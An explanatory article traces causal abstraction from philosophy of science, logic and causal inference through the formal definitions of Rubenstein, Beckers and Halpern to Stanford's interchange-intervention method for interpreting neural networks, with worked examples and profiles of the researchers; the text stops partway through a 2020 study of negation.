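# Causal abstraction research and the philosophers, logicians and causal-inference researchers who build it

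## What causal abstraction is and why it drew on philosophy and logic

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple description of a complicated system gets that system's causes and effects right. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues list its applications to weather patterns, human brains, batteries, epidemics and artificial neural networks. Causal abstraction has become one of the main theories behind mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The theory grew out of philosophy of science, logic and causal inference (the study of how to infer cause and effect from data and experiments).

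A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers that encode the input, such as the words of a question or the pixels of a picture, pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the totals, for instance replacing every negative total with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come out right, and nobody writes down a method for the network to follow.

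Anyone who has a network's files can print every weight and activation. In that sense, as Geiger and colleagues point out, people already know all the low-level causal facts about the network. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog calls this something of a paradox, because a person can trace every operation and still not know whether the network handles a particular kind of input, treats groups of people fairly or is safe to deploy. The post's example is a small network that adds three numbers without error. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Both methods give the same output for every input, such as 9 for 1, 3 and 5, so checking outputs can't show which one the network uses.

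Guessing that the network does what a person would do is risky too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

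Sharkey and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability from the older practice of building models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, and from methods that explain one decision at a time by finding which parts of the input mattered. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network solves a whole class of problems. Networks are hard to interpret neuron by neuron because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. A researcher who wants to state the algorithm therefore has to say which parts of the network belong together, and needs a way to find out if that answer is wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes in its definition of the field the requirement that explanations be causal and falsifiable. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe have observed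 that the term "mechanistic interpretability" often signals membership of a research community more than a method. Geiger and colleagues report this observation but use the term in its narrow sense, in which causality is central.

### A thermostat described twice

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. Variables that nothing else in the model affects take their values from outside it. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and the variables that depend on it then update by their own rules.

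Take a wall thermostat of the old kind, with a metal strip that bends as the room cools until it touches a contact and closes a circuit. A model of its parts could have the room temperature and the dial setting as inputs, and three rules:

- bend = dial setting − room temperature
- current = 1 if the bend is above zero, otherwise 0
- furnace = on if the current is 1, otherwise off

With the room at 22 degrees and the dial at 20, the bend is −2, no current flows and the furnace stays off. Suppose someone pushes the strip with a finger until the bend is 3. The rule for the bend no longer applies, because the finger now sets the bend. The rules for the current and the furnace still apply, so current flows and the furnace lights. The push does not change the room temperature or the dial, because an intervention affects only what is downstream of it.

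A householder would describe the same device by its function. If the room is colder than the dial setting, it is "too cold", and if it is too cold, the heating is on. This is also a causal model, with fewer variables. Researchers call it the high-level model and the description of the parts the low-level model. Comparing the two requires an alignment map (unrelated to AI alignment), which is a stated correspondence between the high-level variables and parts of the low-level system. "Too cold" corresponds to the strip, with any bend above zero counting as yes and anything else as no. "Heating" corresponds to the furnace, and the current has no high-level counterpart.

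Setting "too cold" to yes in the high-level model turns the heating on, and pushing the strip past zero in the detailed model lights the furnace. The match holds for every bend, room temperature and dial setting. Informally, one model abstracts another when corresponding interventions on the two models lead to corresponding results. The high-level model loses information by treating a bend of 1 and a bend of 3 as the same, but this is harmless because the furnace responds the same way to both.

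Suppose that in a second thermostat the strip only moves a pointer on the display, while an electronic sensor controls the furnace. The furnace still runs exactly when the room is colder than the dial setting, but pushing the strip doesn't turn it on. The householder's model therefore makes a false prediction if "too cold" is mapped to the strip, but is correct if "too cold" is mapped to the sensor. A claim of abstraction is always about a particular alignment map, and observing inputs and outputs is not enough to test it.

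Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with a neural network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, two middle layers of four neurons each, and one output. The proposed algorithm takes inputs of 0 or 1, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and returns 1 if both checks give the same answer. In the first middle layer, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both neurons are zero when the first two inputs match, and exactly one neuron is positive when those inputs differ. Since neither neuron's value alone is enough to tell whether the first pair matches, the alignment map uses whether the two values are equal.

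When the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second pair matches, so the algorithm returns 0. The network's output is above zero, which the map also translates as 0. Overwriting the first two neurons with zeros, as if the first pair had matched, lowers the network's output to zero, which translates as 1. Setting "the first pair matches" to true in the algorithm also gives 1.

### What the older disciplines had ready

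The idea that one system needs descriptions at several levels reached this field from the study of the brain. The neuroscientist David Marr, in the 1982 book *Vision*, explained it with a supermarket cash register. One can ask what the machine computes and why. It computes addition, and the reasons lie in ordinary facts about shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. One can also ask how it adds, which means asking what representation of numbers it uses and what algorithm, for instance Arabic numerals and the schoolroom rule of carrying. And one can ask what physical parts carry the algorithm out. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the wires of the register. (An earlier memo, Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four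 levels, with a separate one for the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed.)

Researchers can inspect the physical level of a trained network and easily observe its input-output behaviour, but they don't know what algorithm it uses. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that without some interpretation Marr's scheme applies to a trained network only trivially, because one can call the activations the representation and the whole calculation the algorithm in any network, which explains nothing.

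Marr's evidence about algorithms in the brain was mostly indirect. Different algorithms fail in different ways, and Marr and Tomaso Poggio, for example, gave up their first theory of how the brain matches the images from two eyes because it did not fit experiments on human perception. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask what would be left to explain if scientists could record and alter any activity in a brain at will. They note that many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that good explanations would still be far off. Researchers do have that access to artificial networks, so they need an account of what such experiments would establish.

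Philosophers of science had been working on an account of intervention. Interventionism, the view that James Woodward set out in 2003, holds that if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way is a means of changing Y. The difficulty is specifying which ways of changing X are right. Low atmospheric pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings a storm, so barometer readings predict storms, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring one. Yet an experimenter who moved the needle to match the weather would still find a correlation between the needle and storms. Likewise, patients may recover because someone handed them a pill, even when the drug in it does nothing. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, gives conditions that rule out such cases. An intervention on X must take complete control of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses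 X, or share a cause with Y that affects Y by such a route, and it must leave Y's other causes as they were.

The standard objection to this view is that it is circular, because it defines an intervention in terms of causes. Woodward accepts that the account does not reduce causation to something else, but argues that it is still informative because one can use other causal facts to test whether X causes Y. The objection matters little for work on neural networks, because researchers know the low-level causal structure before they begin, and overwriting an activation with a program is very close to an ideal intervention.

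Causal inference supplied the equations. Their use goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them the form that most of the field now uses. In Pearl's framework each equation stands for a separate mechanism, and an intervention deletes the equation for one variable, puts a constant in its place and leaves the other equations alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows with a short piece of algebra why this adds something to statistics. Let U and V stand for outside influences, and suppose that

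Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Replacing the second equation with this one leaves the solutions for X, Y and Z unchanged, so correlations among the three cannot distinguish the two versions. But changing Y changes Z only in the original version. The same problem arises with the three-number adder, where several internal structures fit the observed behaviour and only an intervention on an intermediate value can distinguish them.

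Logicians, by contrast, studied such models to learn which statements follow from which. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had analysed "if A were the case, B would be the case" through possible worlds: the sentence is true if B holds in the worlds closest to ours in which A holds. This analysis leaves open what makes one world closer than another. In a causal model, one can compute whether the sentence is true by replacing an equation and solving the rest. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), Joseph Halpern built a formal language for sentences such as "if Y were set to y, X would be x" and found sound and complete axioms for it, meaning axioms that prove exactly the sentences that hold in every causal model of a given class. One axiom is that if W would take the value w anyway, forcing it to w changes nothing else.

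This kind of work reveals errors that are easy to miss. Pearl and David Galles had claimed that for models without feedback, the equations put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found that their argument failed. They had dismissed an axiom about "or" as irrelevant, but a proof may need that axiom even if its conclusion doesn't contain "or". Models without feedback correspond exactly to a subclass of Lewis's structures. The correspondence fails for a slightly wider class of models, in which feedback is allowed but the equations always have a single solution.

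The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that even the rule for inferring B from "A" and "if A, then B" can fail in the rich language that the philosopher Rachael Briggs devised for interventions. In the thermostat example, let the room be at 18 degrees and the dial at 20, so that the current is 1 and the furnace is on. It is true that if the current were set to 1, then if the bend were set to −2, the furnace would be on, because a current held at 1 no longer depends on the strip. Since the current is already 1, the rule would let us conclude that if the bend were set to −2, the furnace would be on, which is false. The inference fails because setting a variable, even to the value it already has, cuts it off from its causes.

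Logic also helped to justify treating an algorithm as a causal model. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, defined a class of computer programs and a class of structural equation models, and proved that the two support the same conditional claims and obey the same axioms. Geiger (2023) showed the practical use of this idea in a talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*. Researchers write both the network and the hypothesis about its algorithm as causal models, then run intervention experiments to see how far the two agree.

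### Who counts as trained, and who as absorbed

These disciplines overlap. Pearl and Halpern are computer scientists, but philosophers study their work closely, and Halpern's 2011 paper is about a philosopher's logic. A department's name is therefore a poor guide to what someone learned there. The remaining questions are who builds causal abstraction research and how many people with formal training have gone into interpretability work.

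A person is formally trained if they have, or are completing, a research degree in philosophy or logic, or a doctorate whose subject was logic or causal inference. This includes someone who wrote a doctoral thesis on causal models in a computer science department. Degrees in linguistics and in Symbolic Systems (Stanford's interdisciplinary programme in computer science, philosophy, linguistics and psychology) are counted separately, because students in either may learn a great deal of logic or hardly any, and the degree's name doesn't indicate which. Adding them to the main figure would inflate it, but leaving them out altogether would hide a possible route into the field.

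A person is absorbed if they have a paid job working mainly on the interpretability of neural networks. A philosophy professor who occasionally publishes on the subject is therefore formally trained but not absorbed, while an engineer who works on it full time, with a computer science degree and a thesis on another topic, is absorbed but not formally trained. Author lists don't give enough information to classify such people. *Causal Abstraction* lists eleven names and two affiliations, Stanford University and the Pr(AI)²R Group, but no degrees, so evidence of training has to come from people's professional pages, published papers and official records.

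## How philosophers and computer scientists defined abstraction between causal models

Between 2014 and 2019, twelve people, in various combinations, wrote five papers that turned the informal idea of matching interventions into exact definitions. Most of the later papers began from a flaw or gap in an earlier one.

### Variables built from pixels

Researchers in causal inference usually start with a list of variables and try to work out which cause which. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) asked where the variables come from. An image consists of thousands of pixels, but a viewer reacts to features of the image, such as a face. The pixels make up the face rather than cause it, so nobody can change the face without changing pixels. To say that a feature causes a behaviour, researchers therefore have to say which images count as the same.

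Their answer was to group images by their effects. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if

P(T | man(i)) = P(T | man(j))

where T is the behaviour and man(i) means that an experimenter replaces whatever image was there with i and changes nothing else. The cause of the behaviour is then the variable that records which class the image is in.

In their running example, a horizontal bar in the image makes the behaviour more likely. One outcome of a hidden coin flip also makes it more likely and puts a vertical bar in the image. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1 with neither influence, 0.4 with the coin's influence alone, 0.5 with the horizontal bar alone and 0.9 with both. Someone who only observes will find four kinds of image, one for each probability, and vertical bars will look like a cause. An experimenter who draws the bars will find only two kinds, because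 drawing a bar doesn't change the coin. Images with a horizontal bar give 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9, and all other images give 0.25, the average of 0.1 and 0.4, with or without a vertical bar.

Each of the four observed classes lies entirely within one of the two causal classes. Chalupka and colleagues proved that this happens in almost all cases, a result they called the Causal Coarsening Theorem. Researchers therefore need only one experiment for each observed class, rather than one for every image. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, if the hidden influence alone had also given 0.5, an observer would have put images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar in the same class, although their effects differ.

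This first paper took the behaviour as given, but *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), by Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, built the effect out of small measurements as well. They simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images. A horizontal bar usually made half of the neurons fire together in a pulse, and a vertical bar usually made the same neurons fall into a 30-hertz rhythm. The other neurons fell into a rhythm half the time, whatever the image. The algorithm grouped images by their estimated effects, and it grouped recordings by how likely each image was to produce them. It recovered the right four classes of image and four classes of response, and ignored the other neurons' rhythm. Grouping recordings by similarity alone would have split every class of response in two, depending on whether that rhythm was present.

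The same paper defines an intervention that sets a high-level cause to a value c as any low-level change that results in c. The choice of low-level change doesn't matter, because all the low-level states in a causal class have the same effect. But the framework covers only one cause and one effect, and gives no way to compare two models with many variables each.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) provided that comparison in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Their motivating example was total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Trials that changed patients' diets to raise it gave contradictory results because total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one harmful and one protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has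 no definite effect.

Their definition compares a low-level model L with a high-level model H, each with its own list of allowed interventions. A function τ translates every state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level one, which makes it a precise version of the alignment map. A second function, ω, translates interventions. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

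τ(P_L after i) = P_H after ω(i)

where P stands for the probability distribution over the states of each model. On the left, one intervenes on the detailed model and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention and carries it out in the simple model. Intervening and then abstracting must give the same answer as abstracting and then intervening. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute, and all the later definitions keep this condition in some form.

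Rubenstein and colleagues also required ω to reach every high-level intervention and to preserve order, so that if one low-level intervention extends another, their translations do too. Suppose the high-level model records only the sum of two quantities, and the first quantity is always 1 unless someone changes it. Setting the second to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting the first to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The intervention on both quantities extends the intervention on the second alone, but their translations, "set the sum to 0" and "set the sum to 1", contradict each other. The order requirement rules this case out, even though the two routes agree for each intervention taken alone.

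One of their theorems says when averages can serve as causal variables. Take two causes and two effects, with

Z₁ = 2W₁ + W₂
Z₂ = W₁ + 2W₂

Each cause contributes 3 in total to the effects, so the average of the Zs is always 3 times the average of the Ws. Setting the causes to 4 and 0, or to 2 and 2, gives the same average effect of 6. In general, if n causes each contribute a in total to m effects, the multiplier is an/m. The 2017 paper prints a/m, which Beckers and Halpern later corrected. If the two causes contributed unequal totals, the same average of the Ws could produce different average effects, as with total cholesterol. The theorem also depends on which interventions are allowed, and here they set all the causes together or all the effects together.

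Two more theorems follow. One covers leaving out variables that nobody intervenes on, and the other covers replacing a process that unfolds over time with a model of its resting state. The second theorem explains how a model with feedback loops can correctly summarise a process that has none.

### Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformation is far too permissive, partly because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between models. For example, one model might describe a working thermostat and another a broken one whose furnace is always off. If the room is certain to be warmer than the dial setting and no interventions are allowed, the furnace stays off in both models, so the model of the broken thermostat is an exact transformation of the model of the working one.

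They therefore defined a uniform transformation, in which the match must be possible for every probability distribution over the low-level model's outside influences. A distribution that makes the room cold exposes the broken thermostat, since the working furnace lights and the broken one can't. Beckers and Halpern proved that this requirement is equivalent to one that does not mention probability. For each setting u of the low-level outside influences there must be a high-level setting, τ_U(u), such that

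τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i, where M(u, i) is the state that a model reaches from u after i. The two routes now have to agree case by case.

Their own example against exact transformation was more extreme. It used two unrelated models, each an exact transformation of the other because τ sends every state of one to a single state of the other. Uniformity does not exclude this pair, although they say it does, because a τ that ignores its input also meets the uniform condition. Only their later requirement that τ reach every high-level state excludes it.

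Another weakness of uniform transformation is that the modeller can choose ω freely. Suppose lamp 2 copies lamp 1 in one model, and the two lamps are independent in another. The only allowed interventions set lamp 1 in the first model and set both lamps to the same value in the second. If ω matches turning lamp 1 on with turning both lamps on, and turning lamp 1 off with turning both off, matched interventions produce the same lamp states in both models. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although lamp 1 controls lamp 2 only in the first.

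Beckers and Halpern's remedy was to derive ω from τ. Take all the low-level states that are compatible with an intervention and translate each of them. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, then the translated intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation. They illustrate this with an election in which 99 voters form three groups of 33 and the high-level model records only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so this intervention has a translation. Setting one voter's vote to yes leaves the total anywhere from 1 to 33, which does not correspond to setting the total to anything. (The framework in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also avoids a separately chosen map for interventions.)

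A high-level model could still be more detailed than the low-level one. For example, one could add a master switch to the high-level model and have τ translate every low-level state to a state with the switch on. The high-level model could then behave in any way when the switch is off. To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern required every high-level state to be the translation of at least one low-level state. A τ-abstraction is a relation that meets both this requirement and the case-by-case condition, where ω is derived from τ and τ_U also reaches every high-level setting.

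A τ-abstraction comes with a list of allowed interventions, and a model can easily qualify if the list is short. In a strong abstraction, the modeller can't choose the list. The match must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation, and those translations must include every possible intervention on the high-level model. The householder's model of the thermostat with the metal strip is not a strong abstraction. Fixing the current at 1 is compatible with any bend and any state of the furnace, so it translates as doing nothing. But in a warm room, fixing the current at 1 lights the furnace, whereas in the householder's model the heating is off if nobody intervenes. The householder's model is a τ-abstraction only if interventions on the current are off the list. If the detailed model leaves out the current and makes the furnace depend directly on the bend, the abstraction is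 strong.

Beckers and Halpern thought that an abstraction could be useful without being strong. Physicists describe a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy, which depend on its speed, height and mass. Fixing only the mass corresponds to no intervention in the high-level model, yet it changes both energies, so the abstraction is not strong. The abstraction works if the only allowed interventions set speed, height and mass together. Another example is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, with one high-level variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500, and setting one can restrict the other.

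Constructive abstraction, the last and strictest notion, is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables fall into separate groups. Each high-level variable depends only on its own group, and a further group may hold variables that the high-level model ignores. The simplified thermostat is an example, since "too cold" depends only on the bend and "heating" only on the furnace. Beckers and Halpern expected this kind to be the most common in practice. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but they had no proof. They also named explainable AI as an application, since people there often have a complete causal model that is too complicated to understand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues generalised these definitions in 2025.

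### Measuring the error

All of these definitions require a perfect match, which scientific models rarely achieve. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt had applied their method to wind and sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific, and one of the high-level states it found corresponded to El Niño, the periodic warming of those waters. But the high-level model's predictions were only roughly right. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) used this case to develop a definition of approximate abstraction in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*.

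They measured how far apart the two routes end. For a given intervention and a given setting of the outside influences, one route gives the high-level state τ(M_L(u, i)) and the other gives M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)). The modeller chooses a measure of distance d between high-level states, and the error of the abstraction is

min over τ_U of max over i and u of d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

The maximum takes the worst case among all allowed interventions and outside settings. The minimum takes the translation of the outside settings that is most favourable to the high-level model. If the error is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction, and if the error is zero, it is a τ-abstraction.

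In the averaging example, changing the second equation to Z₂ = W₁ + 2.2W₂ makes each unit of W₁ add 3 to the total effect and each unit of W₂ add 3.2. If the high-level model multiplies the average cause by 3.1 and each cause can range from 0 to 10, its error is largest when one cause is 0 and the other is 10. With W₁ at 0 and W₂ at 10, the true average effect is 16 and the high-level model predicts 15.5, an error of 0.5.

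Judging an abstraction by its worst case can be too strict. One could set a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore added a version with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that a high-level intervention is carried out by each low-level means. This version averages the error over those means and over the outside influences, then takes the average for the worst high-level intervention. In the averaging example, if people nearly always set the two causes to similar values, the error is close to zero. Another version, for people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones, measures the probability that the error exceeds a chosen threshold.

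The size of the error is hard to interpret without knowing d, which Beckers and colleagues left the user to choose. A user who doesn't care about a variable can give it no weight, and a model that always gets that variable wrong can then still score perfectly. They also found that the bound on the total error depends on the order of the steps. If a modeller first abstracts exactly and then approximates the high-level model with error α, the total error is at most α. In the reverse order, τ may magnify the low-level error, and the bound becomes k times α, where k is the greatest magnification. Rischel (2021) later argued that a good measure of error should be compositional, so that the error of a chain of abstractions follows from the errors of its steps.

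### The authors' training and posts

Sander Beckers has the most varied record of the group. According to the CV on Beckers's web page *Talks*, Beckers took a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Antwerp in 2004 and then studied three subjects at Leuven. The first was philosophy, with a master's in 2006 and a dissertation on Wittgenstein and ethics. The second was mathematics, with a master's in 2011 and a dissertation on deduction in a formal logic. The third was computer science, with a doctoral thesis, *Actual Causation: Definitions and Principles* (2016), on what it means for one particular event to have caused another.

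Since then Beckers has held a visiting fellowship and six postdoctoral posts, in several kinds of department:

| Years | Institution | Department or centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Cornell (visiting fellow, with Halpern) | Computer science |
| 2018–2019 | Utrecht | Philosophy and religious studies |
| 2019–2021 | LMU Munich | Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy |
| 2021–2023 | Tübingen | Machine learning cluster, in a group on ethics and epistemology |
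| 2023–2024 | Amsterdam | Institute for Logic, Language and Computation |
| 2024–2025 | Cornell (with Halpern) | Computer science |
| 2025– | University College London | Statistical science, on causality in healthcare |

Beckers, who has philosophy degrees and a doctorate, has continued to work on causal abstraction and gave a keynote at a workshop on causal abstractions and representations in July 2025. But none of the posts Beckers has held was mainly for interpreting neural networks.

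Joseph Halpern was already established. The University of Toronto's *Dr. Joseph Halpern* lists a bachelor's degree there in 1975, a Harvard doctorate in 1981 and a job at IBM's Almaden research centre from 1982 until 1996, when he moved to Cornell. He won the Gödel Prize and the Dijkstra Prize, two of the main awards in theoretical computer science. The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026) quotes him telling an audience of economists that he was "someone with a Ph.D. in mathematics, who calls himself a computer scientist", speaking on a subject studied mainly by philosophers. His doctorate in mathematics may or may not have been in logic, so the degree alone doesn't settle whether he counts as formally trained. Finger Lakes Daily News' *Joseph Y. Halpern* records that he died on 13 February 2026, aged 72.

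Frederick Eberhardt, who worked on the first and last of the five papers, has a degree in philosophy and mathematics from the London School of Economics and a master's in data mining from Carnegie Mellon. According to his own page, his 2007 doctorate from Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department was in Logic, Computation and Methodology. He taught at Washington University in St. Louis and, according to the VideoLectures biography *Frederick Eberhardt*, returned to Carnegie Mellon for two years in 2011 to work on causal discovery. He is now a professor of philosophy at Caltech, with a courtesy appointment in computing. He still works on building causal variables from raw measurements, and the abstract of his Hong Kong talk for the AI & Humanity Lab, *Learning Causal Representations* (2025), mentions applications in climate science, economics and neuroscience. Software engineers at Caltech's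 Schmidt Academy worked with his group to implement the method.

Krzysztof Chalupka was a doctoral student in Caltech's programme in computation and neural systems, and Pietro Perona was in electrical engineering. Chalupka's doctoral thesis develops the theory of causal features, which counts as formal training in causal inference. The publication list *Krzysztof Chalupka* on csauthors.net dates the thesis to 2017 and ends with a 2020 paper on classifying videos, which is not evidence of a job in interpretability. Chalupka was also a guest scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where five of the exact transformation paper's seven authors worked in 2017. Its two lead authors, Paul Rubenstein and Sebastian Weichwald, had second affiliations with a machine learning group at Cambridge and with a centre that the Max Planck Society runs with ETH Zurich. The other two authors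 were at Amsterdam's Informatics Institute. None of the seven listed a philosophy department.

### An early reader in AI safety

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth reviewed Beckers and Halpern's paper in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a post on an online forum. Wentworth thought the paper's main advance was to derive the translation of interventions from the translation of states, but doubted its conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive because of an example from physics. One can describe a fluid by following each particle, or by recording how much mass and momentum there is at each place. Both descriptions contain the same information, but the particles at each place keep changing, so no fixed grouping of particles gives the fluid's variables, as a constructive abstraction would require.

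In the comments, Wentworth withdrew this example because it was not a τ-abstraction, and concluded that the definition probably applied to fewer cases than it had seemed to. A second attempt used a model that shuffles its variables, with the order of the shuffle as another variable. This is like putting two letters in two boxes, with a switch that decides which letter goes in which box. A high-level model that tracks the letters needs the switch to locate either one, so both of its variables depend on the same low-level variable and their groups must overlap. Wentworth believed that this was a strong abstraction but not a constructive one, did not rule out that some other τ would make it constructive, and asked readers to look for a flaw. Nobody in the thread settled the question.

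One commenter, who was doing research under Eberhardt, had also thought the conjecture obviously false. But each attempt at a counterexample had failed, and both the commenter and Eberhardt wanted to see Wentworth's counterexample. The commenter also pointed to the paper on approximate abstraction and called the intervention distribution its most useful idea.

In February 2023, a research agenda on formalising abstractions of computations linked to the review, and in August 2024 so did a post on where the variables of a causal model come from. Almost three years after the review, an update to the thread reported that people had begun trying to apply these tools to AI. It recommended the Stanford AI Lab's post on explaining neural networks through causal abstraction.

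## Interchange interventions at Stanford

The Stanford AI Lab post summarised a method that a group at the university had been developing since 2020. Beckers and Halpern's definitions require interventions such as "set the sum to 9", but nobody knows in advance which activations in a trained network represent 9. The Stanford researchers obtained them by running the network on an input whose sum is 9. If part of the network carries the sum, its activations in that run will represent 9. An interchange intervention copies them into a run on a different input.

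### Swapping a value between two runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explained the method with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The test has seven steps:

1. Propose a high-level model. Here it is an algorithm that computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z.
2. Choose an alignment map. Suppose that S corresponds to a group of neurons, L, in the middle of the network.
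3. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm S is 3, and both outputs are 6.
4. Run both on a source input, (4, 5, 6). Now S is 9, and both outputs are 15.
5. Run both on the base input again, but overwrite S with its value from the source run, and overwrite L with its activations from the source run.
6. Compare the outputs. The algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network passes if it also gives 12.
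7. Repeat with other pairs of inputs. The share of pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

Since 12 is not the correct sum for either input, the network can't pass by giving its usual answer to one of them. An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, so the network does not use L to carry x + y on this input. An output of 15 would suggest L carries the whole sum, including z. Any other wrong number would suggest L carries only part of S, or S mixed with something else. A failure counts against the algorithm and the alignment map together, because the network might still compute x + y somewhere else.

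A single pass is weak evidence, because a network that adds the last two numbers first and stores y + z at L would also pass. The swap would bring in 5 + 6 = 11, and adding the base's x would give 1 + 11 = 12. This pair of inputs can't separate the two methods because x and z both rise by 3 between base and source. The Stanford AI Lab's post uses a base of (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which does separate them, since a network that stores x + y gives 9 + 5 = 14 and one that stores y + z gives 1 + 11 = 12.

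Now suppose that a network adds correctly and stores x + y at L, but L can't represent anything above 17, and a neuron elsewhere carries the excess. Four tests might go like this:

| Base | Source | Algorithm's prediction | Network's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | pass |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 9 | pass |
| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 14 | pass |
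| (2, 2, 2) | (9, 9, 1) | 20 | 19 | fail |

In the last test, the source's x + y is 18. The swap copies the 17 at L but not the 1 on the other neuron, so the network outputs 17 + 2 = 19. The network passes on three of the four pairs, which gives an IIA of 0.75, although its output is always correct on ordinary inputs.

The formal definition of IIA comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. If there are n possible inputs, then

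IIA = (number of base and source pairs on which the outputs agree) / n²

The order of a pair matters, as the first two rows of the table show. The adder's 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs. A network that reads sentences has far too many pairs to test, so researchers usually draw a random sample. If every possible pair passes, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network in Beckers and Halpern's sense. This early version of the test covers one intermediate variable at a time.

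Before this, researchers often used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as x + y, from a network's activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues showed how probes can mislead, using a network that computes three internal numbers, x + y, x + y + z and z, and outputs the second. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first number, but the network never uses that number. An interchange intervention on it leaves the output for (1, 2, 3) at 6, whereas the algorithm predicts 12.

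### Why the test cases came from linguistics

The method needs a task for which somebody can write down a plausible algorithm, including its intermediate values. For many tasks given to neural networks, such as recognising a cat in a photograph, there is no agreed list of steps. But linguists and logicians have spent decades working out how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts, and some of their rules are exact enough to program.

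The Stanford group used natural language inference, a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One rule is that "not" reverses entailment. "Dance" entails "move", so "not move" entails "not dance". Logicians call this downward monotonicity, and it is part of natural logic, a family of systems for reasoning directly with sentences of ordinary language. Researchers can use such rules to generate thousands of sentence pairs for which they know the right answer and the value of every intermediate step.

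Linguistics also gave researchers a reason to look beyond a network's correct answers. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic. Anyone who understands "the puppy loves Sandy" also understands "Sandy loves the puppy", because people recombine known parts by known rules. Researchers test whether networks are systematic by leaving certain combinations out of training. But Geiger, Richardson and Potts pointed out in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) that a network can pass such a test without having any particular internal structure. Using Marr's vocabulary, they asked whether a network follows the right algorithm as well as producing the right behaviour.

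### The 2020 study of negation

Geiger, Richardson and Potts built 2,678 sentence pairs by hand. They took sentences from an existing collection and replaced one noun in each with a more general or more specific one, such as "plants" with "flowers" in "The three children are not holding plants". Each replacement gave two pairs, one in each order. Not holding plants entails not holding flowers, but not holding flowers doesn't entail not holding plants, because the children could be holding some other plant. In 1,202 of the pairs, the replaced noun was in the scope of "not".

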